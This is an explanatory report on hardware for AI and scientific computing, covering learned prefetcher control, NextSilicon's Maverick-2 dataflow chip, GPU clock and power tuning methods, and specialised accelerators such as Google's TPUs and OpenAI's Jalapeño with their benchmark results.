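Almost all of the possible gain came from switching between two data prefetchers, Berti and Gaze, so a processor could include only those two and choose between them every 200,000 instructions. Always using Gaze would lose about 1.5% of performance on average compared with always choosing the better one, since Berti is better in 45% of these intervals and using Gaze there loses 3.4%. A method closely related to Micro-Armed Bandit, which tries both prefetchers and records how each performs, cut the average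 loss to 0.41%. A small decision tree that used only the program's memory requests cut it to 0.47%, without having to try both prefetchers to compare them.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the decision tree perfect information about which prefetcher would have performed best in the previous interval. The loss fell to 0.32%, but most of this improvement disappeared if the information arrived one interval late or was wrong 10% of the time. So a run-time controller has to be quick, and even a very good one gains only about 1% in this test.

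That is much less than Athena's 5%, and the test conditions probably explain much of the gap. The simulated memory in *Beyond Static Policies* had roughly eight times the bandwidth, so a wrong prefetch did less damage. Athena could also turn prefetching off, which is the best choice for some programs when bandwidth is scarce. Adaptation seems to help most when a fixed choice can slow a program substantially, and very little when all the choices are decent.

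### A chip that changes its wiring

A prefetcher is a small part of a processor, whereas Maverick-2 applies run-time adjustment to the arithmetic itself. An ordinary CPU works through a list of instructions, and most of its circuits fetch those instructions, put them in order and move data to where it is needed. NextSilicon's co-founder Ilan Tayari said at the chip's launch that only about 2% of a typical CPU's area does arithmetic, according to The Next Platform's *NextSilicon Takes Aim At CPUs And GPUs With “Maverick-2” Dataflow Engine*.

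Maverick-2 is a dataflow processor, in which each arithmetic unit is temporarily assigned one operation and performs it whenever its inputs arrive. In a loop that calculates a × x + b for a million values of x, one unit multiplies each x by a and passes the result to a second unit, which adds b. While the second unit finishes one value, the first works on the next, and the chip fetches no further instructions.

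To produce such a layout, the compiler first turns ordinary C, C++ or Fortran code into a graph of operations. The software then finds the busiest parts of the program, which typically take up about 80% of its running time, and assigns each operation in them to an arithmetic unit. The rest of the program runs on 32 small conventional cores on the chip's edges or on a separate CPU. If the rest, about a fifth of the original running time, gets no faster, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to about fivefold.

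NextSilicon calls a finished layout a mill core. The Next Platform counts 224 blocks on the chip, each with hundreds of arithmetic units, and one block can hold several mill cores. While the mill cores run, the software records which paths the data take. Jon Peddie Research's *NextSilicon’s dataflow processor reconfigures itself* describes the several rounds of measuring and rearranging that follow, in which the software separates the likely paths from the unlikely ones. The chip can make extra copies of the mill cores for busy routines and delete mill cores it no longer needs.

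NextSilicon gives two different figures for how long its chip takes to reconfigure itself. Its chief executive, Elad Raz, writes in NextSilicon's *Maverick-2* that the hardware reconfigures in nanoseconds. The company's slides, *Dataflow Instead of Von Neumann Architecture* (2026), say that the chip adapts to a workload "within minutes of run time". Both can be true if the first refers to loading a layout and the second to finding a good one. A few minutes of adaptation would matter little in a simulation that runs for days, but a job that takes seconds would finish before the chip had adapted to it.

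FPGAs can be rewired at a much finer level than Maverick-2. An engineer builds multipliers and adders of any width out of small logic elements, but the clock speed is lower and each new design takes hours to compile. Maverick-2 comes with finished arithmetic units that run at 1.5 gigahertz, and only their operations and connections change. This makes it less flexible than an FPGA but much quicker to rearrange. It also spares programmers from designing circuits, although The Next Platform points out that the vendors of many FPGA tools also promise to convert ordinary code automatically.

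### The trial at Sandia

AI is a large part of why Sandia is interested in Maverick-2, a startup's chip. Stephen Nellis of Reuters reported in May 2026 that Nvidia and AMD are increasingly designing their chips for AI and that supply is short. Simulations of nuclear weapons need double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64 bits per number, and by some measures Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin chips are slower at it than their predecessors. Maverick-2 supports double precision. James Laros, who runs Sandia's programme for testing new kinds of computer, said the laboratory works with smaller companies to make sure it can always get the chips it needs.

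The test machine, Spectra, has 64 nodes with two accelerators each, and every accelerator holds two Maverick-2 dies. Sandia Lab News' *Not the largest supercomputer, but maybe the most interesting* lists three programs that Spectra could run from the first day: HPCG, a standard supercomputing test that solves large systems of equations; LAMMPS, which simulates the movement of molecules; and SPARTA, which Sandia's researchers use to simulate thin gases.

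Sandia accepted the machine in May 2026. Laros said in NextSilicon's announcement, *Spectra Supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories Achieves Full System Acceptance* (2026), that the machine had run all the specified benchmarks and applications and met the laboratory's criteria for this phase. This shows that 128 of these accelerators can work together reliably enough to run real scientific programs, a considerable achievement for a new type of processor. The announcement includes no speeds, power measurements or comparisons with GPUs. It also omits the acceptance thresholds, so readers can't tell how demanding they were.

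Earlier, when NextSilicon launched the chip, Laros called the HPCG results impressive and said they hadn't needed extensive changes to the code, according to insideHPC's *NextSilicon Says Maverick-2 Chip Delivers up to 10x Boost*. This supports part of the company's claim that existing programs run without rewriting. Sandia still planned to evaluate how far that holds for other software.

The performance figures come from NextSilicon's own tests:

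| Test | What it mainly exercises | Maverick-2's result | NextSilicon's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUPS | Updates to scattered places in memory | 32.6 billion updates a second at 460 watts | 22 times a CPU, nearly 6 times a GPU |
| HPCG | Memory access while solving equations | 600 billion operations a second at 750 watts | Equal to a leading GPU at half the power |
| PageRank | Following links in a large network | No absolute figure | 10 times leading GPUs |
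| STREAM | Memory bandwidth | 5.2 terabytes a second | 1.86 times a GPU's performance per watt |

The Next Platform complains that NextSilicon didn't say which CPU and GPU it had used. This matters because all four tests depend heavily on memory. If the GPU had slower memory than Maverick-2, which uses the second-newest generation of HBM, part of the difference would be due to memory rather than the processor. The power figure for HPCG is also uncertain, because The Next Platform gives 600 watts for the same result. The company's headline claim of "up to 10x" comes from PageRank, but on HPCG, the only one of these tests that Sandia also ran for acceptance, Maverick-2 was no faster than a GPU.

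None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rewiring. That would require running the same program on Maverick-2 twice, once with the compiler's first layout and once after the software had rearranged it. Without such a test, the gains could come from the dataflow design, the memory, the adaptation or any combination of them.

Harder tests may provide better evidence. Nellis reported that Sandia would decide in autumn 2026 whether to try the chips on problems that closely resemble its weapons work. ServerNews' *LANL испытает ускорители Maverick-2* (2026) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since set up a much smaller system, with four accelerators, so that its staff can adapt a wider range of programs and fix problems together with NextSilicon. Even if this goes well, large machines could be years away. Astra, the first computer in Sandia's programme, showed in 2018 that Arm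 processors could handle such simulations, but Los Alamos did not deploy a full-size machine partly based on Arm processors until 2024.

### How far the results reach AI

In the thesis, Bera also tested the learned techniques on traces from the 4th Data Prefetching Championship, which include AI, graph mining and data-centre workloads that were not used in the design, and found that the benefits carried over. But the techniques are for general-purpose processors, and large models do most of their calculation on GPUs and TPUs.

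A prefetcher has little to predict when a chip runs a language model. The chip needs the same weights in the same order for every token, so software can plan in advance when to copy them. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because these models select each expert only shortly before using it. A learned prediction might reduce the wait for that expert's weights.

A more basic obstacle is that prefetching can't increase memory bandwidth, which usually limits decode. It only hides the delay before data arrive, and every wrong guess would make the bandwidth shortage worse. Pythia did the most harm when a program already needed nearly all the available bandwidth.

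Learned control could still help AI indirectly, by speeding up the CPUs that prepare data and run the tools AI agents call. The programs on these CPUs are irregular and resemble the ones in the simulations much more closely. Speeding them up by a few percent would make a whole AI system faster only to the extent that the GPUs spend time waiting for the CPUs.

The only evidence on Maverick-2 running large models is one line on the closing slide of NextSilicon's *Breaking the CPU and GPU Boundaries in Simulation & Modelling* (2026). It reports success with "disaggregated small-batch decode", which means running decode for a few users at a time, on different machines from prefill. The slides don't name the model or give a speed.

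At the memory bandwidth of 5.2 terabytes a second that NextSilicon measured, Maverick-2 would take 13.5 milliseconds to read 70 billion one-byte weights. A roofline calculation therefore gives a single user at most 74 tokens a second, compared with 69 on Nvidia's H200, which has a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. Rearranging Maverick-2's arithmetic units would not raise its limit, because the limit depends on memory bandwidth. It would be worth measuring whether Maverick-2 uses less electricity than a GPU while waiting for memory, or comes closer to its limit than a GPU does.

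NextSilicon argues that AI models change too fast for specialised chips, so adaptable ones are a better fit. In the slides, it lists four notable models released between April and August 2026 and asks whether a $100 million chip makes financial sense when the next model may work differently. Raz says a specialised chip costs over $150 million and takes at least three years to develop. OpenAI and Broadcom developed Jalapeño in much less time, even by the longest count, and NextSilicon itself needed eight years and $303 million in funding to deliver Maverick-2. However, an adaptable chip can spread its cost over many kinds of program, so the comparison depends on how much the models change.

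When NextSilicon was raising money around 2018, investors asked why anyone needed general-purpose hardware if AI was all matrix multiplication. The company answers that recent models use many other operations, such as new forms of attention, and have parts that are active only some of the time. New operations do appear every few months, but multiplication by large tables of weights still makes up most of the arithmetic, and a fixed grid of multipliers does that very efficiently. Adaptable circuits would be better overall only if they saved more on the other operations than they lost on the multiplications.

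ServerNews notes that operators increasingly use dataflow chips from Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova to run trained AI models, since the design suits work limited by memory bandwidth. This is only weak evidence for the value of rewiring during a run, because Groq's chips follow a schedule that the compiler fixes beforehand. A fixed schedule works because a server may run the same model for weeks and the sequence of operations hardly varies.

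The number of users, the length of their conversations and the mix of prefill and decode do vary, and all of them can shift within seconds. Maverick-2's software takes minutes to work out a new layout, so it couldn't produce one for each shift. It might prepare a few layouts in advance and switch between them in nanoseconds. It isn't known whether that would beat a GPU, which can already make a simpler adjustment by changing its clock speed.

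## Measurements of GPUs tuned to the job to save power

Data centres can save electricity by slowing the clocks of GPUs they already own. Where a site is short of power, this can also let it do more AI work, because the power saved can run additional chips.

### Why slower chips can produce more

A large part of a busy processor's power goes on switching transistors. This dynamic power grows roughly as the square of the voltage times the clock frequency:

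P ∝ V² × f

A slower clock also needs less voltage. If the voltage falls in proportion to the frequency, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues assume in *AdaptShift* (2026), dynamic power is proportional to the cube of the frequency, so slowing the clock by 20% roughly halves it (0.8³ = 0.51).

The rest of the power does not fall this way. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts at full clock speed, of which 600 follow the cube rule and 400 stay constant. At 80% of full speed it draws about 707 watts. A decode job that spends its time waiting for memory runs about as fast as before and uses 29% less energy. A job limited by arithmetic takes 25% longer but uses 12% less energy. At 40% of full speed the GPU draws 438 watts, but the arithmetic job takes two and a half times as long and uses 10% more energy than at full speed. That job uses the least energy at about 70% of full speed.

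Energy per token is power divided by tokens per second, so the output of a site with a fixed power supply is that supply divided by the energy per token. At the 80% setting, the same supply can run 41% more of these GPUs. If the operator can obtain the extra GPUs, total output rises by 41% for the memory-limited job and by 13% for the arithmetic-limited one. Where chips are scarcer than electricity, slowing them down may save money but does not raise output.

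### What the default settings leave out

By default, control software supplied with the GPU sets its clock speed. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) call this software the governor in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Nvidia does not disclose exactly how it works. According to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), such software slows the GPU when it is idle, overheating or power-limited, and otherwise sets the highest clock speed the GPU can sustain.

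The governor has no information about the purpose of the work, so it cannot take into account that a user would accept a slightly later answer, or that a GPU which finishes early will only wait for other GPUs. It also keeps the clock high while the arithmetic units wait for memory.

The default settings are sometimes slower as well as less energy-efficient. *Reducing Compute Waste* reports a matrix multiplication that ran 2.4% faster and used 15% less energy when the researchers roughly halved the memory clock. The GPU had probably reached its power limit, so the power saved on memory could go to the arithmetic units.

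The crudest way to save power is to lower the cap on the GPU's total power. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, cites an experiment in which lowering the cap on Nvidia's A100 from 250 to 175 watts cut the energy used for inference by 23%. In another, caps reduced the energy used by the model LLaMA-65B by 22 to 24% and its performance by 5 to 8%.

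### Nvidia's power profiles

Nvidia released a more refined version with its B200 GPU. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (2025) describes presets that change several settings together. The user names the type of job, such as AI training or inference, and chooses between efficiency (Max-Q) and speed (Max-P). The main settings, listed in Nvidia's *Components and Concepts*, include the power cap, the highest core clock, the memory clock and how quickly idle NVLink connections (the fast links between GPUs) enter a low-power state. A profile can also switch some of these links off.

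Nvidia's engineers tested the finished chips to find good values for each preset. The values stay the same throughout a job, and some, such as the high-bandwidth memory clock, cannot change while a job is running.

Nvidia tried Max-Q on four AI models and four scientific programs. These are two of each:

| Program | Speed lost | Data-centre power saved | Extra output from a power-limited site |
|---|---|---|---|
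| DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 9% | 6% |
| HPL (linear equations) | 1% | 13% | 12% |
| GROMACS (molecular simulation) | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Nvidia summarises the results as up to 15% less energy at over 97% of performance, and up to 13% more throughput. These figures are roughly consistent, since a GPU with 97% of the speed and 85% of the power does 0.97 / 0.85 = 1.14 times as much work per watt. But they combine results from different programs. GROMACS had the largest power saving and lost 1% of its speed, while DeepSeek-R1 saved 12% and lost 3%. The AI models gained 6 to 8% in throughput, so the 13% figure is nearly twice the gain for AI. Nvidia attributes the difference partly to the scientific programs' higher clock speeds, which leave more power to save, and to the AI models' heavy use of NVLink.

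Lowering only the B200's core clock to save 5% of the data centre's power reduced performance by 10%, so a power-limited site would produce about 5% less in total (0.90 / 0.95). The training profile saved the same amount of power but reduced performance by only 1%. Nvidia explains that the B200 already runs at an efficient combination of voltage and frequency, and that lowering the core clock does not reduce the power used elsewhere in the system.

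The older H100 gave larger savings when Nvidia set no limit on the slowdown. Work per watt rose by 12 to 32%, while performance fell by 3 to 16%.

Max-P increases speed rather than saving power. It moves power from links and memory that a job hardly uses to the arithmetic circuits, which makes the job 2 to 3% faster at the same total power. Nvidia's *Optimize Data Center Efficiency for AI and HPC Workloads with Power Profiles* suggests using it when a site has power to spare, for example overnight. The gain is small because the GPU already runs near its top speed, where a little more speed takes a lot more power. Memory-limited jobs usually gain nothing because they don't reach the power limit.

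### The projection for Rubin

Nvidia projects that operators of its Rubin systems could fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. The projection covers much more than changes to clock speeds. Data centres normally reserve the maximum power for every rack, although the racks rarely all need it at once. Nvidia's DSX MaxLPS package monitors the power that GPUs and racks draw and reallocates unused allowances. It also includes power profiles and a cooling design that accepts water at 45°C, which reduces the electricity used by chillers. Nvidia says in its documentation that the full 40% requires a building designed for such cooling, and that training leaves less spare power than inference.

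In inference tests of parts of the package, the company reduced the power reserved for a rack of GB200 chips from 125 to 90 kilowatts, and for a Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts, without losing throughput. The same total power could then supply 39% more GB200 racks or 35% more Rubin racks.

A trial at the cloud company Lambda had a more modest result. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *英伟达展示DSX MaxLPS技术，AI工厂每兆瓦token吞吐量最高提升40%* (2026), 19 servers on the power budget of 16 produced 24% more tokens a second. Since there were 19% more servers, each produced about 4% more on 16% less power. Slower clocks can't explain the higher output per server, so some of the gain probably came from other changes to the set-up.

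### A setting for every kernel

A profile applies the same settings to a whole job, although the bottleneck can change many times a second. A GPU runs a job as a sequence of small programs called kernels, each doing one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. *Reducing Compute Waste* examines how much energy a separate setting for every kernel could save.

The researchers used a small version of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion weights, and an RTX 3080 Ti, a gaming GPU. They ran each of the 46 kernels in a training step at many combinations of core and memory clock speeds, which took about three days. They then chose a combination for each kernel so that the whole step took no longer. For example, one multiplication could run 10% slower and save 31% of its energy because other kernels had become slightly faster.

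Using one setting for each pass through the model saved only 2%, while using one for each kernel saved 15.6%. When the researchers repeated the measurements, the per-kernel saving fell to 14.6%, with a 0.6% slowdown. A drop like this is normal, because the best of many noisy measurements usually looks good partly by chance. The same search found a saving of 9.6% on a different GPU, the A4000.

Nobody can achieve the full 14.6% saving yet. The researchers measured the kernels one at a time and added up the results, but on their system a clock change could take over 100 milliseconds, longer than many kernels last. The figure is therefore an estimate of what a GPU with much faster clock switching could save on this job.

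### When the new clock arrives too late

Cui and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba ran 2,000 trials on each of three data-centre GPUs to measure the delay before a lower clock speed takes effect. The median delay was 9.5 milliseconds on the H20, 10.6 on the A40 and 22.9 on the GB200, the newest of the three. About one in twenty changes on the H20 took more than 100 milliseconds.

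A decode step can finish in that time. With eight conversations on an H20, lowering the clock from 1,590 to 1,140 megahertz lengthened a Qwen3-14B step from 14.2 to 17.1 milliseconds and cut its energy from 5.8 to 4.7 joules, a saving of 19%. The delay reduces the estimated saving to 7% if the lower clock is useful for only one step, and to 14% if it is useful for five.

Cui and colleagues built a controller, AdaptShift, that takes the delay into account. Before each step it predicts the time and energy at every available clock speed and picks the one that needs the least energy while still meeting the target for response time. If that means a faster clock, it switches at once. If it means a slower one, it first calculates how long the switch may take before it stops being worthwhile:

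T = H × ΔE / ΔP

H is the number of steps for which the slower clock should remain useful, ΔE the energy saved per step and ΔP the reduction in power. The controller switches only if at least 75% of past changes took less than T.

In the H20 example, the saving is 1.1 joules a step and the power falls by about 130 watts, so T is roughly 8 milliseconds for one step. Fewer than half of the H20's clock changes are that quick, so the controller leaves the clock alone. For five steps, T is about 42 milliseconds. Three quarters of the changes finish within that time, so the controller changes the clock.

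The researchers replayed real traffic from Microsoft and Alibaba on all three GPUs. AdaptShift used 20 to 40% less GPU energy than Nvidia's default. In one test, removing the delay check cut energy use by only about another 4%, but raised the share of requests that missed the token speed target from under 2% to 29%.

Much of the saving depends on the GPUs having spare capacity. AdaptShift produced 73% more tokens per joule than the default when traffic was at a quarter of its original rate. At one and a half times the original rate, it produced 14% more, and over 5% of requests missed the token-speed target. A data centre that is short of power is presumably busy, so the 14% figure is the better guide to how much extra work it could do.

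### Separate clocks for prefill and decode

*DualScale* (Basit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested software that sets GPU clocks separately for prefill and decode. The tests ran Llama 3.3 70B on 16 H100s, with some GPUs handling only prefill and the others only decode. Every five minutes, the software used recent traffic to decide how to divide up the GPUs and which clock speeds to start from. A second controller then adjusted the clocks from batch to batch. Although decode gains so little from a fast clock, it did not always get a slower one than prefill. In one period at about two thirds of full load, the starting speeds for both phases were between 1.08 and 1.35 gigahertz.

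For prefill, the controller plans up to eight batches ahead, because a slow batch also delays every request queued behind it. For decode, it sets the lowest clock speed that should still produce each token within 100 milliseconds.

With request timings from Microsoft's Azure service, DualScale used up to 39% less energy for prefill and 48% less for decode than DistServe, an existing system that the researchers ran at the maximum clock speed. Most of the saving came from choosing better fixed speeds and a better division of the GPUs, which on average saved 20% for prefill and 33% for decode. Adjusting the clocks during the run cut the remaining energy use by 15% for prefill and 6% for decode.

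Slowing the clock helps decode a lot, but continually adjusting it adds little. Decode's load changes slowly because each request stays for hundreds of steps, whereas prefill work arrives in bursts. Live control still helped decode when the traffic forecast was wrong. In one five-minute period with more requests than expected, the fixed clock speeds were too low to meet the token-speed target, and the controller raised them. Basit and colleagues tested each period separately, so the results don't include the overhead of rearranging the GPUs between periods.

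### Reinforcement learning for language models

Sharma and colleagues at Nvidia studied reinforcement learning, which matters more directly for building new models. A language model writes several answers to each problem, software scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is mostly decode, while adjusting the weights involves much more arithmetic.

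The researchers first tried a range of fixed clock speeds on H100s and GB200s. In the best result, GPU energy per training token fell by 28% and throughput fell by 0.4%. In that test, 8 H100s generated answers and 32 trained the model, and each group spent part of its time waiting for the other. When the same GPUs alternated between the two tasks, they spent less time waiting and the savings were 5 to 12%.

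Their controller, EE-RL, searches for good clock speeds while the training runs. Longer answers take longer at any clock speed, so it has to account for length when it compares times. It runs the first 15 to 45 updates of the model with the default governor and fits a formula that predicts the governor's time from the number of tokens. Then it tries slower clocks for a few updates at a time, keeps the most efficient setting that retains at least 98% of the predicted speed, and continues to check that setting.

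EE-RL saved 4 to 17% of GPU energy in eight runs on H100s. No run lost more than 2% of its throughput overall, although two lost 2.5 to 3% during the search. The search reduces the saving. In the best run, EE-RL saved 22% once the controller had settled on its clock speeds, but 17% over the whole run. Sharma and colleagues expect the search to matter less in production runs, which can last for thousands of updates. They tested each set-up with only one controller run, and their energy figures leave out the other processors, the network and the cooling.

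### Which of these are automatic

| Method | How the settings are chosen | When they change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power profiles | Nvidia's engineers prepare presets and the user picks one | At the start of a job | Default settings |
| Kernel-level control | Researchers test the combinations beforehand | At every kernel, if switching were fast enough | Default settings |
| DualScale | Software predicts speed and power | Every five minutes and between batches | Maximum clock speed |
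| AdaptShift | Software predicts speed and energy | Before a decode or prefill step | Default settings |
| EE-RL | Software runs trials during the job | After trials, and when the work changes | Default settings |

Only DualScale, AdaptShift and EE-RL adapt to a program as it runs. People still decide how much slowdown is acceptable, and DualScale and AdaptShift need measurements of the GPU before they can start. Nvidia plans to add tuning based on live measurements to a later generation of its profiles. MaxLPS already moves power between racks automatically, within limits the operator sets.

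DualScale's results suggest that presets can provide much of the benefit when the work is steady. Automatic control should help more with bursty traffic or a new job that nobody has tuned.

### What the savings mean for the pace of AI

A site that cuts each GPU's power by 15% can run about 18% more GPUs on the same power supply (1 / 0.85). If each runs at 97% of its former speed, total output rises by 14%. An operator who can't get the extra GPUs loses 3% of output but has a lower electricity bill. Tuning therefore adds compute only at sites that are short of power and can get more chips.

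Tuning also provides this gain only once. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows by 14% in about six weeks. The 8% gain that Nvidia measured for DeepSeek-R1 equals less than four weeks of that growth, and even the 40% projected for Rubin equals less than four months. The gain could still be valuable to a company whose next power connection is a year away. A new chip with better performance per watt may save more power, but it means replacing the hardware.

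Energy savings don't always make room for more GPUs, because a site's limit applies to the power it draws at any moment. AdaptShift saves the most when traffic is light and raises clock speeds when traffic is heavy, which is when the site is most likely to reach its limit. To use the average saving to run more GPUs, the operator also needs a cap on the GPUs' combined power. A preset with a lower power cap provides one directly, and MaxLPS provides one for a whole group of racks.

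The extra compute lets researchers run more experiments at the same time, but each one takes slightly longer. Nvidia's profiles slow jobs by 1 to 3%, so a 30-day training run would finish up to about a day later.

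## Benchmarks of chips designed for one kind of work

Slowing a GPU's clock leaves all its circuits in place, including many that a language model hardly uses. The more narrowly the designers of a specialised chip define its work, the more of these circuits they can leave out. Google's TPU runs programs made up mostly of matrix multiplication, OpenAI's Jalapeño runs language models but is not meant to train them, and the HC1 from the startup Taalas runs a single model.

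### The systolic array

An ordinary processor fetches two numbers for each multiplication and stores the result. A systolic array avoids most of this traffic by passing numbers directly from one multiplier to the next. It is a grid of cells, each with a multiplier and an adder. In the common "weight-stationary" version, every cell first loads one weight and keeps it. The inputs then move through the grid from left to right, while running totals move from top to bottom.

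For example, a grid of four cells might hold the weights 2 and 3 in its top row and 4 and 1 in its bottom row, and process a token represented by the numbers 5 and 6. In the first clock cycle, the top-left cell multiplies 5 by 2, sends the result, 10, down and passes the 5 to the right. In the second cycle, the bottom-left cell multiplies 6 by 4 and adds the 10 from above, which gives the first result, 34. Meanwhile, the top-right cell multiplies 5 by 3 and sends 15 down. In the third cycle, the bottom-right cell multiplies 6 by 1 and adds the 15, which gives the second result, 21. The next token follows one cycle behind the first, so all four cells soon have work in every cycle.

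Google's first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells. When full, the grid did 65,536 multiplications each cycle while taking in only 256 new numbers.

The fixed layout leaves many cells idle when there are few tokens or the table of weights is small. A single token takes 511 cycles to pass through a grid of that size, and each cell works in only one of them. A stream of 1,000 tokens takes 1,510 cycles and keeps the cells busy about two thirds of the time. A systolic array therefore suits prefill much better than decode for a few users. A table of 100 by 100 weights would fill only 15% of the grid.

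Jouppi, Young and colleagues at Google published measurements of this first chip in 2017, in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. It ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as a CPU and a GPU of the time, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. Part of the lead came from a strict limit on response times, which kept the other two chips from using large batches. Memory bandwidth limited the TPU in four of the six programs tested, and the engineers estimated that the GPU's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

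None of those six programs was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The systolic array outlasted the networks it was built for because their successors also consist mainly of matrix multiplication.

### Google's two newest chips

The first TPU could only run trained models, and Google optimised the second for training, according to the server hardware site ServeTheHome. In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for large-scale training and the TPU 8i for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* calls this the first time the programme has shipped two distinct designs. Network World's *Google bets on workload-specific TPUs with 8t and 8i launch* (2026) describes it as reviving an older strategy, since the fifth generation also had two variants, the v5p and v5e. The generations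 in between mostly had one design each.

Google Cloud says it made the split because training and serving increasingly need different things from the hardware. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, calls the two architectures "purpose-built". But Google Cloud also says both chips support every stage from training to serving. If demand shifts, an operator can presumably move either chip to the other job and accept some loss of efficiency.

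### How Jalapeño keeps data close

Jalapeño belongs to the same broad family of chips as the TPU. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* concludes from OpenAI's patents that it uses a weight-stationary systolic array. Jalapeño's memory is more unusual than its array.

In a chip with one shared memory, data may travel a long way to reach a core, and the cores compete for access. OpenAI divided both the cores and the high-bandwidth memory of its Jalapeno chip into slices and paired them, according to a company talk covered in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Each group of cores reads weights and cached results from its own slice with little delay. When cores have to combine results, they use a separate fast network built for the most common patterns of exchange, and a general network carries all other traffic.

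This works only if the data reach a core before the core needs them. TechInsights reports that OpenAI uses its coding tool, Codex, to find beforehand a good fetching pattern for each size of calculation.

Specialisation has not removed the memory limit. Jalapeño performs 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and reads 15.4 terabytes a second from memory, or about 870 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight is half a byte and needs two operations per token, so the chip needs around 220 tokens in a batch before arithmetic becomes the limit. That is close to the TPU v5e's 240. OpenAI calculates that if bandwidth were the only limit, a group of 128 chips could generate 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for one user, but says the real system is well below this. The paired slices are meant to narrow that gap by shortening the delays between reading, calculating and exchanging results.

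OpenAI also decided against separate chips for prefill and decode. It argues that the mix of work keeps changing, and that an idle accelerator still draws power for its memory and network connections. Suppose half of a fleet can do only prefill and the other half only decode. If the work shifts from an even split to 70% prefill, the prefill chips become the bottleneck, and the fleet can handle only 71% of its former load while more than half of the decode chips sit idle. Separate chips would have to be 1.4 times as efficient as balanced chips that do both jobs to handle the same load. Jalapeño does both, keeps the cache in place and switches off the units that the current phase doesn't need.

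Nvidia has chosen a mixed system. Its Groq 3 LPX rack, which specialises in fast token generation, works beside a Vera Rubin rack, which can handle both phases and training. A change in the mix of work does less harm there than in the example, because the general-purpose rack can take on whatever work there is.

### Jalapeño on InferenceX

OpenAI published the first benchmark results for Jalapeño in August 2026. It ran the tests itself on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and compared Jalapeño with the best results other accelerators had reached by July. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The last column is throughput per kilowatt multiplied by each chip's rated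 power.

| Model | Nvidia chip | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Ratio | Shortest time per request, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Peak throughput per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.03 s and 1.80 s | Jalapeño 11% ahead |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.7 | 1.65 s and 5.99 s | GB300 20% ahead |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.5 | 1.56 s and 5.31 s | GB300 30% ahead |

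A chip reaches its peak throughput with large batches and its shortest response time with few users, so Jalapeño's two figures for each model come from different settings. OpenAI tested a range of settings, and Jalapeño had the better combination of speed and throughput across the whole range.

The kilowatts are rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. OpenAI says Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in these tests. Dividing by 550 watts would improve its result further, but the Nvidia chips may also have drawn less than their rating. The ratings exclude the power used by host processors, switches and cooling.

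Whether to compare the chips per kilowatt or per package depends on what an operator is short of. A megawatt can power 714 GB300 packages or 1,428 Jalapeños, and the Jalapeños would produce 67% more tokens on DeepSeek R1. An operator with plenty of power but only 700 packages of either kind would produce more with GB300s. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* accuses OpenAI of choosing the flattering measure, and puts the GB300's lead per package at 20 to 25%. But the per-package comparison is also uneven, because a GB300 holds two large processor dies and eight stacks of memory, while a Jalapeño holds one die and six stacks. Per stack of memory, Jalapeño is 11% ahead on DeepSeek R1 and about level on Kimi K2.5.

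The most striking figure in OpenAI's results is Jalapeño's 104-fold advantage over the GB300 in throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI compared the chips at 169 tokens a second for each user, the fastest the GB300 could manage. At that speed the GB300 serves very few users at once and produces 118 tokens a second per kilowatt, while Jalapeño, which can run faster, produces 12,258. The ratio is correct, but an operator would run a GB300 this way only for a customer who paid a great deal for speed.

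Nvidia's customers also commonly use multi-token prediction, which the main comparison leaves out. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. With seven correct guesses, one reading of the large model's weights produces eight tokens. OpenAI's charts are labelled as single-token prediction, although ServeTheHome reported from the talk that the Nvidia systems used multi-token prediction throughout. OpenAI ran one comparison in which only the GB300 used the method. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times, and its advantage in response time fell from 3.6 to 2.2 times. This is probably the most useful result, because it compares Jalapeño with a GB300 as operators would use it. Jalapeño should also gain from multi-token prediction once OpenAI adds it.

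It is harder to say how much of the lead comes from specialisation. Jalapeño uses HBM4 memory, while the GB300 uses the older HBM3E, so Jalapeño would have an advantage in decode even if the processors were equally good. Nvidia's Vera Rubin also uses HBM4 and was already reaching customers in August, but OpenAI published no comparison with it. But the tests used the first version of Jalapeño's silicon, and TechRadar reports that a revised version, already in production, should have about 25% better performance per watt.

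The three models were not designed for Jalapeño, and one came from China's DeepSeek and another from Moonshot, so the chip isn't tied to OpenAI's own designs. Moving to a new family of models still takes work. OpenAI needed up to two months to get three models outside its original plans running fast, with AI writing much of the code. OpenAI planned the first installations for the end of 2026, and larger numbers are due in 2027.

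### A chip for one model

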